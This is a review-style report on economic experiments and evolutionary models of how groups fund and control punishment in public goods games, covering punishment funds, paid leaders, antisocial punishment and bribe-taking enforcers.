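### What people choose

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested the model of Sigmund and colleagues with groups of five volunteers. In each round, players could stay out for €0.40 or join a game in which each €0.50 contribution was multiplied by 3.1. In eight groups, players could also pay €0.50 into a "police" fund before learning what others had contributed, pay €0.50 afterwards to fine each defector €1, or do both. The fund fined each defector €1 for every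 player who had paid into it. In the last 15 of the 25 rounds, players who contributed without punishing faced the same fines as defectors.

In the last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid into the fund 87.5 percent of the time, and three or more members never used peer punishment in the same round. But the fund was expensive. If all five players contributed and paid for the police, each earned €0.55, compared with €1.05 if all contributed without a fund. In six other groups that had only the fund, average earnings fell by about a third once the fund began to fine second-order free riders.

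The experiment shows that a fund can last, but it is weaker evidence that people prefer one, because a player who refused to pay while the other four paid saved €0.50 and lost €4. Peer punishers also have nothing to do when nobody defects, so low use of peer punishment does not show that people disliked it. Before the second-order fines began, players used the fund only slightly more than peer punishment, though the model predicts a large majority of peer punishers at that stage.

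In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) divided 238 students into 18 groups of 12 to 14 for 50 rounds. Before each round, every student chose a game with no punishment, one with peer punishment or one with a punishment fund, or stayed out. Students played only with group members who had made the same choice. Most members settled on the fund in six of the nine groups where it fined second-order free riders, and in none of the nine where it did not.

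In the groups where the fund imposed these fines, students earned almost the same in both games, 4.46 units per round with the fund and 4.49 with peer punishment. (These figures include 3 units that everyone received each round.) With peer punishment, however, only 9 percent of players bore the cost of punishing. They earned 3.78 units, while contributors who did not punish earned 4.77.

These second-order free riders made up about three quarters of the players in the peer punishment game. On these averages, they could have closed the gap by each giving the punishers about 0.1 units per round, whereas the fund charged each payer 0.5. Peer payment would therefore have been much cheaper than a fund if people had been willing to pay, but the experiment gave them no way to do so.

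In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) studied whether people would choose second-order fines for themselves. In 25 groups of five students, these fines raised the share of players who contributed from 61 to 97 percent, and average earnings from €0.63 to €0.86 per round. Earnings had fallen in the earlier experiment by Traulsen and colleagues. They probably rose in the later one because the fund was cheaper, since the tax depended on how many people paid it.

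Students then chose between a fund with second-order fines and one without. In ten groups, each student chose every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. Eight of these groups began with a majority against the fines, even though all ten had earned more with them. The other 15 groups each held a single majority vote that applied to everyone for 15 rounds, and 12 of them chose the fines. Average earnings were €0.86 in the groups that voted and €0.64 in those where students chose individually.

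The students who chose individually learned from experience. About 20 percent chose second-order fines in the first five rounds and 55 percent in the last five. But most groups that held a binding vote adopted second-order fines immediately, perhaps because voting for a tax is easier when everyone else has to pay it too.

### Paying a leader to punish

In these experiments, the fund followed fixed rules and nobody profited from running it. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) instead put a person in charge of the fund in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*. This experiment comes closest to a group pooling its money to support an individual punisher.

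Each group had a leader and five followers. In each of 15 rounds, followers could contribute 100 tokens to a public good. Contributions were doubled and divided among the followers. Followers could then give the leader 20 tokens. The leader could fine any follower, taking 40 tokens for every 20 spent, and kept what was left. In a comparison condition, the leader's money came from outside the group.

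Leaders punished defectors more heavily when followers could support them than when funding came from outside. Contributions averaged more than 80 percent in 8 of the 27 groups with follower support and in none of the 18 groups with outside funding. But average contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions, because groups with follower support tended to do either very well or very badly.

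Results depended heavily on whom the leader punished. Ten leaders fined both defectors and followers who had not supported them. Compared with the other groups pooled together, their groups contributed more, and both leaders and followers earned more. Seven leaders fined only defectors and received little support. Five fined only non-supporters and earned 43 tokens more per round than their followers. The difference was 5 tokens for leaders who fined both defectors and non-supporters.

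The payoffs help to explain why some leaders ignored defectors. A follower saves 20 tokens by not supporting the leader, so the leader can make this unprofitable by spending 20 on a fine of 40. A follower who does not contribute saves 60, so deterrence costs the leader 40. The leader also gets no share of the public good. Leaders who fined both groups did not earn significantly more than those who fined only non-supporters, so profit gave leaders little reason to protect the public good as well as their own income. (Ozono and colleagues classified leaders by how they behaved, so followers' behaviour may also have influenced which type a leader became.)

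A leader who first punishes those who don't pay for punishment may still be acting in the group's interest. In *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017) had groups of four contribute up to 20 tokens to a public good and then pay up to 9 into a fund. The fund confiscated the earnings of whoever had contributed least to the public good or paid least into the fund, then of the next lowest, until its money ran out.

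When each token in the fund could remove only one token from a player, a full fund held only 36. A lone defector among three full contributors had at least 44, so fining defectors first left nothing for fining non-payers. Payments to the fund and contributions both stayed low. Contributions were high only when the fund fined non-payers first and then defectors. When each token could remove three, the fund had enough to punish both, and the order no longer mattered.

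One version of the fund fined only people who did not support it. This version collected plenty of money but did not produce high contributions to the public good. Its surplus was about as large as in the version that also fined defectors, so someone who could keep the surplus would gain nothing extra by protecting the public good.

### Punishing the wrong people

Peer punishers can also abuse their power, often by taking revenge. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman re-examined several earlier experiments in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*. In groups of four that stayed together, the top contributor received between 18 and 32 percent of all punishment. In two of the experiments, people who had been punished in the previous round were responsible for over two thirds of the money taken from top contributors. They did not know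 who had punished them, but presumably suspected the top contributor. Top contributors who were punished then tended to contribute less.

Cinyabuguma and colleagues then let people punish each other for punishing. After every third round, 128 students saw how much each person had fined below-average, average and above-average contributors, and could fine that person for it. Students used less first-order punishment than in the earlier experiments, and punishment of top contributors disappeared by the last round. Earnings were somewhat higher.

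But these fines did not support a norm of punishing free riders. In groups where students judged only their own members, they were fined about 86 cents for taking $1 from above-average contributors and about 29 cents for taking $1 from below-average contributors. Since it cost 25 cents to take $1 from someone, even the smaller fine more than doubled the cost of punishing a free rider. Students who did not punish at all were the least likely to be targeted, unlike the non-punishers in Kamei and colleagues' experiment.

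Rewards could make matters worse if they went to anyone who punished. If peers had refunded the 25 cents every time, at least 18 percent of the refunds in the re-examined groups would have gone to people who punished the top contributor. To avoid this, those who pay must know what both the punisher and the target did. The Turkana also expect punishers to consult others and keep the punishment proportionate. According to the review *Punishment*, punishment promotes cooperation more effectively when a group decides on it by consensus.

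Antisocial punishment is also a problem for theory. Most models let only contributors punish, and let them punish only defectors. In a 2011 model of an optional public goods game, David Rand and Martin Nowak let every type punish every other type, and punishment no longer increased cooperation. Players used it mainly to protect themselves against competitors. For instance, contributors replace non-participants in the model of Hauert and colleagues, but non-participants can block this step if they can fine contributors.

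Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, reply that antisocial punishers also face free riders. In their simulations of players on a grid with a multiplier of 3, contributors who punished could not survive when the only other players were defectors who punished. When defectors who did not punish were also present, they had an advantage over antisocial punishers because they did not pay to fine contributors. They formed a thin layer around each cluster of punishing contributors, which kept the two kinds of punisher apart. In one simulation, a single surviving cluster of punishing contributors eventually took over a population of 640,000.

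This protection requires punishment to be fairly expensive relative to the fine. If antisocial punishers could collect rewards, their costs would fall and the protection would weaken. The mechanism also depends on people interacting with the same few neighbours. Szolnoki and Perc find that in a randomly mixed population, defectors win whenever the multiplier is below the group size.

Coordination does not remove the danger either. Boyd et al. did not let free riders join forces against contributors. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) considers all possible strategies in a public goods game with punishment. Coordinated punishment can still emerge, but antisocial punishers can also coordinate, and the resulting institutions are less stable.

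### Enforcers who take bribes

A fund makes private revenge harder because members do not choose whom to punish. But it gives a great deal of power to whoever runs it, and Sigmund and colleagues leave open who would oversee them.

In *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers*, Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2019) model pool punishers who sometimes accept bribes instead of imposing fines. Nobody fines second-order free riders in this model, so honest pool punishers would die out. Bribes give punishers an income that other contributors lack.

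Suppose that in the five-player game from the start of the report, punishers pay 0.4 into the fund and half of all encounters between a punisher and a defector end in a bribe of 1. A lone punisher among four defectors loses 0.4 by contributing to the public good and 0.4 by paying into the fund, but expects 2 in bribes, for a net gain of 1.2. Corrupt punishers can therefore invade when rare. However, they earn more than other contributors only while defectors, whose behaviour they are supposed to prevent, make up over 20 percent of the population.

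Liu and colleagues find that contributors, defectors and punishers can settle into a steady mixture or replace each other in a cycle. The steady mixture is possible only if a bribe is worth more to the punisher than it costs the defector. If the punisher receives exactly what the defector pays, their conditions allow only cycles or universal defection.

Bribery can also make a strong enforcer harmful. *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (2022) describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which leaders with greater power to punish raised contributions when the public good gave low returns. When participants could offer bribes, strong leaders reduced contributions. In the paper's own model, corruption does not always lower contributions; the effect depends on how readily contributors and defectors offer bribes.

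One remedy is for contributors to pay punishers. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, model a different kind of corruption, in which punishers can defect without being punished. Small payments from cooperators to punishers can destabilise such a society and allow punishers who also cooperate to spread. The resulting society is highly stable and better off, even if some people remain more powerful than others. This may be the strongest theoretical argument for paying punishers once enforcement exists. Punishers paid by cooperators have a reason to keep cooperators numerous, unlike those who live on bribes and therefore need defectors.

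Penalties for corrupt officials can also help, but they may not be enough. *Bribe and Punishment* (Verma and Sengupta, 2015) models officials who demand bribes for services that citizens are entitled to. Penalising the official more heavily than the citizen can reduce bribery, but how much depends on how people change their strategies over time.

### Conditions that favour each arrangement

Peer punishment is cheapest in small groups where few people defect. If every punisher fines every defector, then with the costs that Sigmund and colleagues use, a fund becomes cheaper once the share of defectors exceeds 25 percent in a group of five, but only 1 percent in a group of 101.

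A group can avoid much of this cost if one punisher is enough. In the experiment in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, members differed in how much they had to give up to punish, and groups tended to leave punishment to the strongest member without discussing it. Monetary incentives also influenced whether people punished. Rewarding one well-placed punisher could therefore work well in a small group whose members know each other's strengths.

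Peer rewards also require more acts to be visible than a common fund does. If people notice half of all free riding and others notice half of the resulting punishments, at most a quarter of free riding can lead to a reward for the punisher. A fund's own records show who has paid into it, even in a large group, so only contributions to the public good need to be observed.

The kind of public good affects how much damage antisocial punishment does. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in southern Europe, where such punishment has traditionally been common. It harmed cooperation in an ordinary public goods game. But when the lowest contribution determined what everyone received, punishment substantially increased contributions and left people better off. Peer punishment may therefore be safer for tasks that fail if anyone holds back, such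 as maintaining a flood barrier, than for those where each contribution adds to the total.

A fund needs an authority that can make everyone pay, and a binding vote can provide one, as in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues. Members also need some control over whoever holds the money, because if a leader can fine anyone who withdraws support, people may have to keep paying even when the leader takes bribes or ignores defectors. Peer rewards are less reliable because people can stop giving them, but that also makes it easier to stop rewarding someone who punishes unfairly.
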